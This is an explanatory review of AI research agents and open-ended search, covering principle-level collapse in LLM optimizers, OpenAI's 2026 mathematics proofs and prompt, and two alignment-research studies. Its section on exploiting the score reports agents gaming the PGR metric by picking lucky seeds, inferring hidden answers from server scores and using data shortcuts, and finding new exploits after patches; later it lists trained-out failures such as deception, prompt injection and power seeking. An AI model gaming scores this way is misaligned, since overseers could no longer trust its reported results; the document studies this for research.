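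These results are stronger evidence against fixed rules for maintaining diversity than against diversity itself. Farahbakhsh and colleagues have not analysed which strategies their agents used, so the agents may have kept a varied set of candidates in their own way. Each figure in the main comparisons also comes from a single run.

Several evaluators from earlier work were also open to reward hacking. On a signal-processing task, AgentDiscover scored 0.926 with the original evaluator, against 0.823 for the next best. With a corrected evaluator, its lead shrank to 0.016 (0.795 against 0.779).

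### Stuck on one principle

A search can keep producing new programs while trying only one design idea. Ran, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *An Important Bottleneck in LLM Optimizers*, call this principle-level collapse, where a principle is the design idea shared by a family of candidates. In molecular design, a principle might be a core structure that every candidate modifies. For GPU kernels, the small programs that run on graphics chips, it might be a way of splitting up the computation.

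To count the principles in use, they take the best candidates so far, find the share *p* that belongs to each principle, and compute an effective number:

*N* = exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*)

*N* is 2 when 50 molecules are evenly split between two core structures, but only about 1.1 when 49 share one structure and one has the other. A run shows strong evidence of collapse when *N* is low, progress has stopped with at least 30% of the budget left, and the best result is still far behind a known solution. The last condition matters because narrowing is harmless once a search has found a good answer. On a small network problem with a known optimum, none of the 25 runs counted as collapsed.

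Of 161 runs on molecules, networks and kernels, 55.3% showed strong evidence of collapse and another 23.0% showed weaker evidence. In 64 of 80 kernel runs, the search ended with at most two effective ways of splitting the computation, while its best kernel took at least twice as long as an expert's. Comparing the text of the programs would not have revealed this, because most of the models kept writing quite different code for the same underlying method. Ran and colleagues chose the cut-offs themselves, and the reference molecule was the best from 100 earlier runs, a demanding standard for any single run. The percentages are therefore best read as a sign that collapse is common in these systems.

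The kernel runs also suggest how a fixed score can lead a search to abandon a useful method. When the first kernel based on a new method beat the current best, the search wrote dozens more like it. When the first one was slower, the method got only a handful of further attempts, and often none if it was much slower. The expert's method nearly always started out slower than the current best. Whether it reached expert speed was associated with whether the search kept working on it, though this was not a controlled test. The pattern is close to what Lehman and Stanley would predict, since the stepping stone scored lowest when it was most important to keep it.

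Ran and colleagues tried the usual ways to add variety to the molecular search. They made the model's output more random, asked for proposals unrelated to earlier candidates, let the model search the web, or combined two or more models. Strong evidence of collapse still appeared in 35 of 65 runs. The average best score rose from 4.03 to between 4.05 and 4.29, compared with 4.70 for the reference molecule. New ideas entered the search more often, but the selection step still concentrated on a few of them.

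After 40% of the budget was spent, they told the model the missing idea, which was the design principle behind the best known molecules, without revealing the molecules. DeepSeek V4 Flash's average score rose from 4.00 to 4.70, level with the reference, and Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 3.98 to 4.49. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 did not improve.

On kernels, the vaguest hint worked best on average. It was only a warning that the search might have settled too early, with encouragement to try a fundamentally different approach. Giving this hint from the start made the final kernels about 17% faster. Naming the expert's method made them slower on average, while naming it and outlining how to implement it made them about 7% faster. Pointing the model in the right direction was often not enough, because it still had to write a fast program.

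Another option is to guide the search toward candidates with uncertain scores as well as those with high ones. *Large Discovery Models* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) pairs a language model with a statistical model that predicts each candidate's score and the uncertainty of that prediction. On AutoResearch, a task in which an agent improves a program for training a small neural network, this combination reduced the error 2.4 times as much as a language model reflecting on its own results.

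But PiEvo, one of the systems Ran and colleagues tested, also models its principles statistically and still got stuck in many runs. It revises its principles when results differ from its predictions, so a direction that reliably gives mediocre results doesn't prompt a revision.

Ran and colleagues did not test an archive with a separate place for each principle. They point out that such an archive protects only principles the search has already found. It would also have to allow further attempts to improve a slow first kernel, since storing the kernel does not make it faster.

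## Open problems in mathematics: fixed targets that AI has reached

In 2026, researchers repeatedly succeeded by choosing a conjecture that had defeated mathematicians for fifty years and telling an AI model to prove it. If people cannot pursue ambitious goals directly, this should be one of the worst ways to do research.

In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture about the unit distance problem. Paul Erdős posed this problem in 1946, asking how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions found with about $2,000 worth of model output. The company began training a new model on 28 August. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, by 21 September this model had resolved more than 100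 long-standing open problems, as well as the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems.

The largest batch followed on 6 October, with OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* reports that the model was given about 4,000 problems and produced 722 manuscripts in 372 groups. If each group counts as one problem, the model solved or made progress on about 9% of the problems. Dent's (2026) *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. A typical result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

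### The cycle double cover conjecture

One proof from July is especially useful here because OpenAI published the instructions that led to it. The proof concerns a conjecture about graphs, which are sets of points joined by edges. A cycle is a closed route along the edges that visits no point twice. A bridge is an edge whose removal would cut off part of the graph, so no cycle can pass through one. The conjecture states that any graph without a bridge has a collection of cycles that together use every edge exactly twice.

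A cube illustrates the cycle double cover conjecture. It has six faces, each bordered by a cycle of four edges. Every edge lies between two faces, so the six borders use each edge twice. The same method works for any graph that can be drawn on paper without crossings, a partial result that OpenAI's *A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture* credits to Jaeger. The problem stayed open for about fifty years because other graphs have no ready-made faces. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra found a proof in just under an hour with 64 agents working in parallel, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*.

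OpenAI's *Prompt used for “A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture”* sets a fixed target. It defines every term, states the theorem, and rules out credit for partial progress, including proofs for special kinds of graph and reductions to another unproved conjecture. It tells the model to assume that a proof exists and to spend at least eight hours before giving up. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* says the secret was telling the AI "to believe in itself". That advice was safe only because the conjecture was true. The unit distance problem was resolved by a disproof, so the same assumption would have led the agents to look for a proof that doesn't exist.

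Most of the prompt concerns how to organise the search, and here OpenAI fixed very little of the mathematics. The agents chose their own approaches, and a lead agent could move them around under rules such as these:

- Begin with very different approaches, and don't tell most agents which one is currently in favour.
- Keep a register of approaches, grouped by mathematical idea and not by wording. If too many agents gather round one idea, redirect some of them.
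- Keep several incompatible routes alive for a number of rounds, and share ideas between agents only after each has developed its own.
- Mark a route as blocked when it depends on an unproved lemma as strong as the theorem itself. Reopen it only if somebody proposes a new mechanism.

These are close to what a paper on quality-diversity might contain. The register addresses a problem Ran and colleagues found in program search, where candidates with quite different text shared the same underlying idea.

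The rule on blocked routes guards against deception in Lehman and Stanley's sense. An agent that has reduced a conjecture to one missing lemma seems nearly finished, but if the lemma is as hard as the conjecture, the agent may be no closer to a proof than when it started. OpenAI evidently expected the agents to misjudge their own progress.

It also had agents attack every candidate proof, looking for specific loopholes. One loophole was allowing a closed route to use the same edge twice. If routes could go along an edge and straight back, each edge could cover itself and the theorem would be trivial.

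### A test with no slope

A proof either establishes a theorem or it doesn't, so a theorem statement lets a search check a finished proof but doesn't help it decide what to try next. Since incomplete proofs earn no partial credit, the score can't lead the search into a dead end, as closeness to the exit did in the maze.

This removes the trap, but it does not make the goal easy to find. Suppose the goal is a string of all ones, and a program starts from a string of zeros, flips one random bit at a time, and keeps each change unless the score falls.

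| Score | Average tries, 4 bits | Average tries, 20 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Number of ones | 8 | 72 |
| 1 for the goal, 0 for everything else | 21 | 1.1 million |
| The trap from the opening section, with the same rule for 20 bits | never succeeds | never succeeds |

With the pass-or-fail score, the program searches freely and eventually reaches the target, but on 20 bits it does no better than guessing. Proofs are far longer, so something else must have guided the model's search. The lack of a misleading score explains only why the model was not steered away from the proof.

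Part of the answer is that mathematicians can check a proof one lemma at a time, and a correct lemma remains true even if the proof it was meant for fails. OpenAI told its agents to return concrete lemmas, constructions or counterexamples and to reject status reports. But a correct lemma may not help solve the problem, and no proof checker can detect that. The agents had to judge which lemmas were promising, presumably using what the model had learned from existing mathematics.

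The test also has to be strict. In February, OpenAI attempted ten research problems and thought its proof for the second was probably correct, but later accepted that it was wrong after outside experts examined it. By August, the company was having its model translate each argument into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A persuasive but faulty argument would fail this check, although someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem.

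People had also chosen the problems. Henry Cohn's *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) describes lists of open problems as invitations that suggest fruitful lines of work to others. Many entries are questions on which mathematicians expect progress to be possible. A model working through such a list relies on judgements that generations of mathematicians have made about which questions are worth asking and which might be solvable.

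### What the theory leaves unexplained

OpenAI named a target in advance and its model reached it, which weakens the broad claim that great discoveries can't be planned. These results are still consistent with the narrower claim that closeness to a distant goal is a poor guide to reaching it.

Defenders of the broader claim have two replies. One is that the model had about 4,000 chances in the October batch, and a method that comes up empty on some 91% of problems is no way to reach a particular one. This is fair as far as it goes, but it doesn't cover the cycle double cover conjecture, where the prompt contained a single target. (A published success does not, of course, reveal how many other conjectures defeated the same instructions.)

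The other reply is that earlier mathematicians had already found the stepping stones, often while working on something else. Spencer, writing about the cycle double cover proof, wonders whether long-standing problems will now be solved with knowledge that people already have but have not pushed hard enough. If so, the model started its search from a huge archive of other people's work, and we can learn little from its success about how to build such an archive. This is plausible but hard to test, since nobody can rerun the model without the literature.

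The Navier–Stokes result shows how difficult it can be to trace the stepping stones to a discovery. *数学在被毁灭？* (2026), an article in the Chinese news weekly 中国新闻周刊, reports that OpenAI's model took 88 hours. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had published major progress on related questions the day before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster accused OpenAI of stepping up its effort after hearing about their work, and suspected that its model had seen unpublished drafts he had used in the company's coding tool. OpenAI denied this, but said it could not completely rule out that user data had played an indirect role in training. Even the milder accusation, that OpenAI responded to news of their work, matters here because knowing that a problem is close to being solved helps a lab choose what to work on.

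It is also unclear how much the rules for keeping the search varied contributed, because OpenAI published one prompt and one success, without a matched run that left those rules out. The October results are some evidence against the rules' importance, since a newer model produced most of them with a single agent rather than a team spread across approaches. A single agent can still try and drop many ideas in three hours of thinking, so variety may still have mattered. But the results suggest that a strong enough model may not need people to organise its search.

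### Are solutions the right target?

On 11 September, three days after OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes result, Terence Tao posted a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). Tao, who was one of the 25, does not usually oppose AI. He had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months earlier (Howlett, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*).

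The medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they object that solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. They argue that famous problems used to be good landmarks because a solution was a sure sign of new insight, which other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying until it could go into a textbook. AI companies rush to announce solutions, leaving no time to isolate the new methods or credit earlier work. The mathematician Thomas Bloom praised the cycle double cover proof but criticised its missing citations.

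The medallists are describing what would be called a wrong goal in other searches. The proofs are correct, so a stricter checker would not help. A correct proof was a reliable sign of understanding when people had to understand a problem to write one, but it became much less reliable once a machine could produce one in an afternoon.

Some of the replies dispute the goal itself. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers (2026) places mathematicians on a spectrum from those who solve problems in order to understand to those who, like him, seek understanding largely in order to solve problems. He does not want a declaration to treat either temperament as wrong. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, goes further in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He points out that mathematicians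 already rely on theorems they have not fully digested, so machine-checked proofs add to their tools. That is a good answer for someone who needs to know whether a statement is true, but a weaker one for someone who wants a method to reuse, which a theorem does not always provide.

Other critics fault the profession itself. M. Levent Doğan, in the second of the two responses, notes that universities have long rewarded mathematicians for the number of papers they produce. Pachter (2026), in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, argues that the profession has not nurtured students and ideas with the care the medallists describe. Both may be right, but if the number of results was already a poor proxy for understanding, producing results much faster makes it a worse one.

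### What happens to the by-products?

The objection rests on a claim close to Lehman and Stanley's, that a search aimed only at its goal misses useful things it might have found on the way. Stanislav Smirnov, another of the 25, told 中国新闻周刊 that the ideas people develop while exploring a conjecture may matter more than its proof. He compared AI to a mechanical digger at an archaeological site, which is faster than people with trowels but may destroy the finds.

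Gowers gives an example from childhood. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which implies that two cubes never differ by a cube. He wrote out the differences between successive cubes, and then the differences between those:

1, 8, 27, 64, 125 → 7, 19, 37, 61 → 12, 18, 24 → 6, 6

The last row is constant and equals 3 × 2 × 1. He found that *n*th powers always end in a row of *n*! in this way. It did not prove the theorem, but it helped him years later, when he met the same idea in class. (Gowers warns that he has partly reconstructed the story.)

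He tells it to illustrate the medallists' point that people learn from problems they fail to solve. But he was pursuing a fixed and wildly ambitious goal, so having such a goal does not by itself prevent a search from producing useful by-products. They are lost when the search discards everything except the answer. In the cycle double cover prompt, OpenAI told the model not to return a partial result, a reduction or an isolated lemma. If any of the 64 agents found something like Gowers's difference sequences, the prompt gave that agent no reason to report them unless they helped the proof.

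The proofs themselves may contain by-products. Maryna Viazovska solved a problem that Cohn had tried for years to solve, and her solution opened many lines of work to which he could contribute. Cohn thinks AI proofs may also hold new and important ideas, but finds them so cryptic and cluttered that extracting the ideas is slow, unpleasant work that earns little credit. OpenAI has partly accepted this. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, from late October, describes the company's manuscripts as "raw research data" and says OpenAI has asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them. One of those manuscripts proves the local smoothing conjecture, about how sharply waves can focus, and with it the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room is needed to turn a needle. Proving both is a large gain from one target, but the second result hardly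 counts as a by-product, because mathematicians already knew that the first conjecture implied it.

So far the evidence on both sides is mostly anecdotal. A fair comparison would count how often later papers reuse methods from AI and human proofs of similar problems, rather than just citing the theorems. It is too early for such a count because most of the AI proofs are only a few months old. In the study of American biologists, the gap between the freer scientists and the rest took four or five years to appear.

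## Nine AI agents on one alignment problem: assigned directions against none

OpenAI told its agents to begin the cycle double cover proof from very different approaches, but it published no matching run without that instruction. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), an alignment study from a few months earlier, does include such a comparison. Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave two teams of nine AI agents the same research problem and the same score. They assigned each agent on one team a different starting direction and assigned none to the other team.

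### Learning from a weaker teacher

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). Developers train chatbots partly by having people rate the answers, which works only as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. A future model might write a million lines of code that nobody can check. Burns and colleagues had no such model, so they used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a larger one in place of the superhuman model. They then tested how well the large model could learn a task when all its training labels came from the small one.

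The large model might copy its teacher, including the teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues hoped it would do better, because a large model has often already learned the relevant knowledge from the text in its original training. For instance, a model that can write complicated code probably has some idea whether the code does what the user wanted. In that case, the labels only have to get the model to use what it already knows.

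Each experiment involves three rounds of training:

1. Train the small model on correct labels. This produces the weak teacher.
2. Have the teacher label new examples, and train the large model on those labels, errors and all. This produces the strong student.
3. Train a separate copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling, the best that the student could be expected to reach.

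The score is the share of the distance between teacher and ceiling that the student covers. Burns and colleagues call it performance gap recovered (PGR), and *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives it as a formula:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that is right 64.6% of the time has covered 4.6 points of the 20-point gap, for a PGR of 0.23. A student at 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97, and one that does worse than its teacher has a negative PGR. Small differences in accuracy change the PGR more when the gap is narrow. One point adds 0.05 here, but it would add 0.25 if the ceiling were 64%.

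When Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, it typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. Adding a term that rewarded GPT-4 for confidence in its own predictions raised this to nearly 80%. Their methods did much worse at predicting which of a chatbot's answers people would prefer, the kind of task that Wen and colleagues later gave their agents.

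### Two researchers and nine agents

Wen and colleagues used a teacher with half a billion parameters (Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat) and a student with four billion (Qwen3-4B-Base). Both are small by current standards, so training a student took less than two hours. The models had to judge which of two chatbot answers was better. Some test questions came from the same collections as the training data and others from different ones, to check that a method also worked on unfamiliar material.

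To set a baseline, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers: training on all the teacher's labels, training only on the labels the teacher was confident about, eliciting judgements from the strong model without labels, and training the strong model to write critiques that help the teacher. The best reached a PGR of 0.23.

The agents were copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each could write code and train models in its own sandbox, and read the others' findings in a shared forum and code store. The sandboxes contained no correct labels. An agent could submit predictions any number of times to a separate server, which returned the PGR. Wen and colleagues prescribed no procedure beyond that. After five days and 800 hours of combined work, the team with assigned directions reached a PGR of 0.97. The whole effort cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

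The researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. If the two researchers worked eight hours a day, they put in 112 hours between them, about a seventh of the agents' total. The agents could also keep testing ideas against the data that determined the final score, so their 0.97 partly reflects picking the best of many attempts. Even so, 0.97 is far above the researchers' 0.23 and means that the student nearly matched one trained on correct labels. The agents achieved this at a price most research groups could afford.

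Wen and colleagues had expected many of the successful directions to fail. One method, with a PGR of 0.93, first looks inside the strong model, without using labels, for a pattern of activity that separates good answers from bad. It then gives more weight to training examples on which this pattern agrees with the teacher. Finally, it makes small random changes to the student's weights, favouring those that make the student confident and lead it to prefer the same answer whichever of the two it sees first.

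Another method (0.78) treats each of the teacher's labels as unreliable evidence of the true label. It estimates how often the teacher errs on different kinds of example, combines this with the strong model's own estimate of the label, and trains the student on the resulting probabilities. A third (0.75) keeps the half of the training examples whose labels best fit the way the strong model already groups them. Wen and colleagues call the third method "alien", but they could still follow it. They report that checking the agents' solutions took far less time than inventing them would have.

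### The same score from different starting points

The directions were deliberately vague, and the agents had to come up with the methods themselves. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 454*, quotes the study's description of the directions as "very ambiguous and short" and gives the example of combining weak-to-strong supervision with ways of drawing answers out of a model without labels. Anthropic's own summary of the work, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), adds that one agent was to use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and another was to think about reweighting the training data.

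With these directions, the team improved faster and finished with a higher score. The agents without directions soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, although Anthropic reports that they still reached almost three times the human baseline of 0.23. Three times that baseline is 0.69, so the directions raised the final score by at least 0.28. The undirected team's gain over the two researchers was larger than that, which suggests that having nine agents work for days mattered more than where each of them began.

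Agents on both teams had the same fixed objective, to raise the PGR, and each saw the PGR of every idea it submitted. Lehman and Stanley stopped using the score to guide the search in the robot maze, but this study did not. It therefore tests whether starting a search from different places helps, not whether agents do better without a goal.

The four-bit trap shows why different starting points can help even when the score is misleading. A hill-climber reaches the goal from only five of the 16 starting strings. If nine climbers all start from the same randomly chosen string, they succeed or fail together, with a 5 in 16 (31%) chance of success. If each starts from its own random string, with the same score and the same way of climbing, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (11/16)⁹, or about 97%. Nobody has shown that the undirected agents were in a trap of this kind, and they may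 just have wasted time on near-duplicates of one another's work.

It is hard to know how far to trust the difference, because there was only one team of each kind. Even if directions had no effect, the directed team would come out ahead half the time. The size of the gap makes luck a less likely explanation, but without repeated runs there is no way to know how much two identical teams would differ. The nine agents in a team do not count as nine repetitions, because they read the same forum and a single good or bad idea could affect all of them.

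The directions may also have helped by supplying knowledge. Besides steering the agents toward different approaches, a suggestion to look inside the model or reweight the data conveys a person's judgement about what might work. Wen and colleagues could have separated the two effects by giving all nine agents the same good suggestion, or nine different suggestions picked at random, but they report neither test. The benefit may also depend on the problem, since *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) later found no benefit from giving five agents different human-written directions.

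### Measuring entropy collapse

Wen and colleagues call the convergence of parallel agents on a few kinds of idea entropy collapse. To measure it, they had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families, such as self-training (in which a model learns from its own predictions), data filtering, changes to the loss function, and methods that use the model's internals. At each step they took the share *p* of the active agents working in each family and computed the Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how evenly a group is spread over a set of categories:

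*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

If seven of nine agents work on self-training and the other two each work in a separate family, the shares are 7/9, 1/9 and 1/9. The large family contributes 7/9 × 0.363 = 0.282 bits and each small one contributes 1/9 × 3.170 = 0.352 bits, for a total of 0.99 bits. The table compares this with other ways to spread nine agents.

| How nine agents are spread | Entropy (bits) | Effective number of families |
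|---|---|---|
| Nine families, one agent each | 3.17 | 9 |
| Three families, three agents each | 1.58 | 3 |
| Seven agents in one family, two in families of their own | 0.99 | 2 |
| All nine in one family | 0 | 1 |

The last column is 2^*H*, the effective number that Ran and colleagues used to count design principles in program search. A team with seven agents on self-training covers three families but is about as varied as one split evenly between two.

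In the experiment, the undirected agents quickly concentrated on a few families of methods, including self-training, while the directed agents stayed spread out. The directed agents' high entropy at the start is expected, because their different instructions started them in different families. It is more interesting that they stayed apart, since they could read about one another's successes on the forum and were free to switch.

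The measure can miss large differences between agents in the same family and overstate small ones between agents in neighbouring families, such as data filtering and confidence weighting. Its maximum also falls as agents finish. Wen and colleagues left out the late stages in which fewer than five agents remained, but even five agents can reach at most 2.32 bits however varied their ideas are, so a decline towards the end of a run is not necessarily a collapse in diversity.

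Still, *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, explains why a measure of the whole group of ideas is needed. Evaluations of systems that generate research ideas usually score the novelty of each idea separately. A thousand ideas could each look new compared with the published literature and yet all be versions of a few templates, which scores for individual ideas can't reveal.

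Tang and Yang (2026) found the same tendency at a much larger scale in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*. They used five agent frameworks and five language models to generate 219,655 research ideas in 155 areas of science, and measured how far apart in meaning the ideas in each area were. The average distance was 0.554, compared with 0.599 for human papers in the same areas, even though the prompts asked for novelty. The most concentrated ideas came from a framework whose agents were instructed to produce something "unlike anything seen before". The AI ideas were more concentrated than the human papers in every one of the twelve fields except mathematics.

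The difference is consistent but modest, about 7.5%, and some of it may come from the uniform way models write up proposals. Mixing models increased variety only a little. Ideas from different language models were 0.570 apart on average, still closer together than the human papers. If this holds for research agents in general, a team built from several companies' models would be less varied than one might expect.

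Communication between agents can make the problem worse. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents discuss a topic and write research proposals, more than 10,000 in all. As the groups grew from three agents to seven, the effective number of different ideas per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47. Multiplying by group size gives about 3.1 ideas for three agents and 3.3 for seven, so the four extra agents added only about 0.2 ideas. Initial variety was highest when the agents wrote down their own ideas before seeing anyone else's. Splitting them into subgroups also made disagreement last longer. OpenAI's prompt for the cycle double cover proof contained a similar rule.

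In both of Wen and colleagues' teams, the nine agents could read everything on a shared forum from the beginning. The forum might have sped up the undirected team's collapse, but it can't have been enough to cause it, because the directed team had a forum too. In the other study, the agents that wrote proposals had only one another's opinions to go on, whereas the agents on the forum could report what happened when they trained a model. Copying a colleague who has a good result is often sensible. Of the ways of sharing findings that Wen and colleagues tried during development, the best was to copy every finding into every agent's sandbox, which let agents come across results they would not have known to search for.

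### How much to specify

Wen and colleagues made that observation about sharing, and several others, while they were still building the system. They describe these findings as consistent patterns across many development runs, but preliminary because they did not test them at full scale. They give no figures for them.

The researchers first tried a fixed workflow that required each agent to propose ideas, write a plan, write the code, run a quick test, run the full training, analyse the results and start again. Agents did worse with this workflow than with none. When an idea rested on an untested assumption, agents following the workflow went on to full training without checking that assumption first. Agents without a workflow tested the assumption in a small experiment and ran full training only if it held up.

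Wen and colleagues also tried replacing the vague directions with a large pool of specific ideas, which Claude generated in advance for the agents to carry out. Progress was much worse, for two reasons. First, the pool was heavily skewed towards a few kinds of idea, particularly self-training, as the undirected team's ideas were. Sampling more ideas and having models debate them reduced the skew but did not remove it. Second, many of the ideas sounded principled but did not work, and agents that had committed to one kept using computing time on it that they would otherwise have moved elsewhere after the first bad results.

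These two findings and the main comparison fit together reasonably well. The search improved when people told each agent roughly where to begin, but got worse when they also decided what it would do next. A vague direction leaves the agent free to respond to its own results, unlike a fixed plan. But the test of specific ideas doesn't isolate the effect of giving more detail, because Claude also wrote those ideas. Specific ideas from experienced researchers might have done better.

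Wen and colleagues also compared their agents with an evolutionary search that used the PGR as its score. They accept that such a search can maintain variety by giving extra chances to neglected directions with low scores, but they object that it judges each idea only by its score. Suppose a method ends with a negative PGR because the updates to the student's weights became far too large during training. An evolutionary search might drop the whole direction. An agent that reads the training log would see what went wrong, change a setting and run it again, and might find that the method was good.

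Ran and colleagues saw something similar when program searches dropped a new kind of kernel because the first version was slow. The argument is sound, but it applies only to searches that select by score alone. It does not cover the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, which combines an archive with a model that reads the logs of failed tasks.

### Where the variety came from

Critics of automated research often say that AI models lack taste, a sense of which ideas are worth trying. Wen and colleagues wonder whether taste matters much when judged only by final results. They point out that estimating the probability that each of the teacher's labels is correct may do worse in practice than plain self-training, even though it sounds elegant. Anthropic suggests that agents that can run many cheap experiments may find by sheer volume what a researcher with good taste would have found.

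This is plausible where a reliable score can sort the results afterwards and each experiment takes an hour or two. It is less convincing as an account of this experiment, because volume alone gave the undirected team nearly three times the human baseline, and the rest of the gain came with directions that people had provided. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, regards setting the directions as the only meaningful part people played in the research, and asks when models will be able to do that too. He understates what people did, since they also chose the problem, built the datasets, wrote the scoring system and threw out the entries that cheated. But the skewed pool of ideas that Claude produced suggests that the agents could not yet set directions well for themselves.

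### Exploiting the score

Wen and colleagues put considerable effort into making the tasks hard to cheat on. On the coding task, for example, they balanced right and wrong solutions at every level of difficulty, so that a model could not guess the label from the difficulty alone. The agents found ways to cheat anyway, and none of the researchers had predicted them. They were of four general kinds:

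- using accidental patterns in the data that happened to go with the right answer
- repeating the same training with different random seeds and keeping the luckiest result
- working out some of the hidden answers from the scores that the server returned
- on the coding task, finding the answers by a route that involved neither the teacher nor the student

All of these are reward hacking, since they raise the PGR without showing how to supervise a stronger model. Anthropic says the researchers detected and disqualified such entries. But when the researchers patched the environment, the agents found new exploits. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extreme, around ten for hundreds of hours of work. With any practical limit, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and used the same exploits.

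Keeping the luckiest result is the hardest of these to tell apart from honest research. Suppose a method has a true PGR of 0.60, and scores vary by chance between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.05. The best of 20 runs will then score about 0.69 on average, so reporting that figure would overstate the method even though every run was real. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that because the agents could submit without limit, their test set was in effect a validation set, meaning data for choosing among methods. It could no longer give an unbiased measure of the chosen method's performance.

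They had also worried that agents would raise the score by adding trick after trick until the method fitted a single dataset. To check, they tracked the length of the code and had Claude rate its complexity. Both rose with the PGR at first, then stayed nearly level while the PGR kept rising, so the later gains did not come from simply adding more tricks. However, even a short program can exploit a quirk of the data.

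Including test questions from unfamiliar sources, the usual safeguard, did not catch everything either. In mathematics and coding, methods that relied on patterns in the data also did well on those questions. Wen and colleagues therefore had the agents work only on the chat task, which was more resistant to such tricks, and kept the other two tasks for checking the results.

### Methods that did not travel

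For that check, the researchers applied two of the agents' methods to mathematics and coding, where the models had to judge whether a solution was correct. They let themselves adjust settings but not add or remove any part of a method. The best method, which had reached 0.97 on the chat task, scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The coding score was still twice the human baseline for that task. This is the strongest evidence that the agents had found a real improvement, because nobody had selected the method for its performance on those tasks.

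The other method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at coding. It depended heavily on the answers the strong model would have given before any training, and these were much poorer on code than on mathematics.

Wen and colleagues then tried one of the agents' ideas on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training infrastructure. The gain of 0.5 points was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this idea the agents' most effective method, but according to the study, it was the one that treats the teacher's labels as unreliable reports, and that method had scored 0.78 on the chat task. The trial therefore does not show how the method that scored 0.97 would have done.

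The cause was similar to that of the coding failure. The method corrects the teacher's labels with the strong model's own preferences, and on the production data those preferences were too faint to correct much. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited the preferences too crudely, by having the model choose between two answers with a single letter, without reasoning first. They may be right, and one attempt with one idea is a limited test. But on the chat task the agents could adapt their methods to the models and data and try again whenever the score was disappointing, while here the method had to work without such adjustments.

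## Ten alignment failures: when breadth of ideas did not help

Two of the researchers on the weak-to-strong study, Jiaxin Wen and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, joined Chen Yueh-Han on a larger study published four months later, in August 2026. Unlike in the earlier study, giving agents different starting ideas did not raise their scores. Chen and colleagues compared many teams instead of two, so their result is less likely to be due to chance. But the model, the problems and the kind of direction the agents received had also changed, and any of these could explain why the two studies disagree.

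### Ten problems and their scores

Chen and colleagues had AARs train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models (two to seven billion parameters), one kind at a time. For each failure, the researchers picked a model with plenty of room to improve. The table shows how far the best method moved that model from its original score towards a perfect one. The results are from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), another version of the paper.

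| Failure | What the model does | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when pressured | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
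| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for a needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief | 26% |

In each run, four agents first searched the literature and wrote a shared survey of known methods. Five AARs, all copies of Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent chose a method, wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results, and trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate server scored the trained model, and the agent posted the result for the other four to read. The agents knew which benchmarks counted but never saw the test questions. A monitoring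 model read their code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied answers from a more capable model.

Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. On each one, the server calculated the share of the gap that a method had closed:

closed = (score − original score) / (1 − original score)

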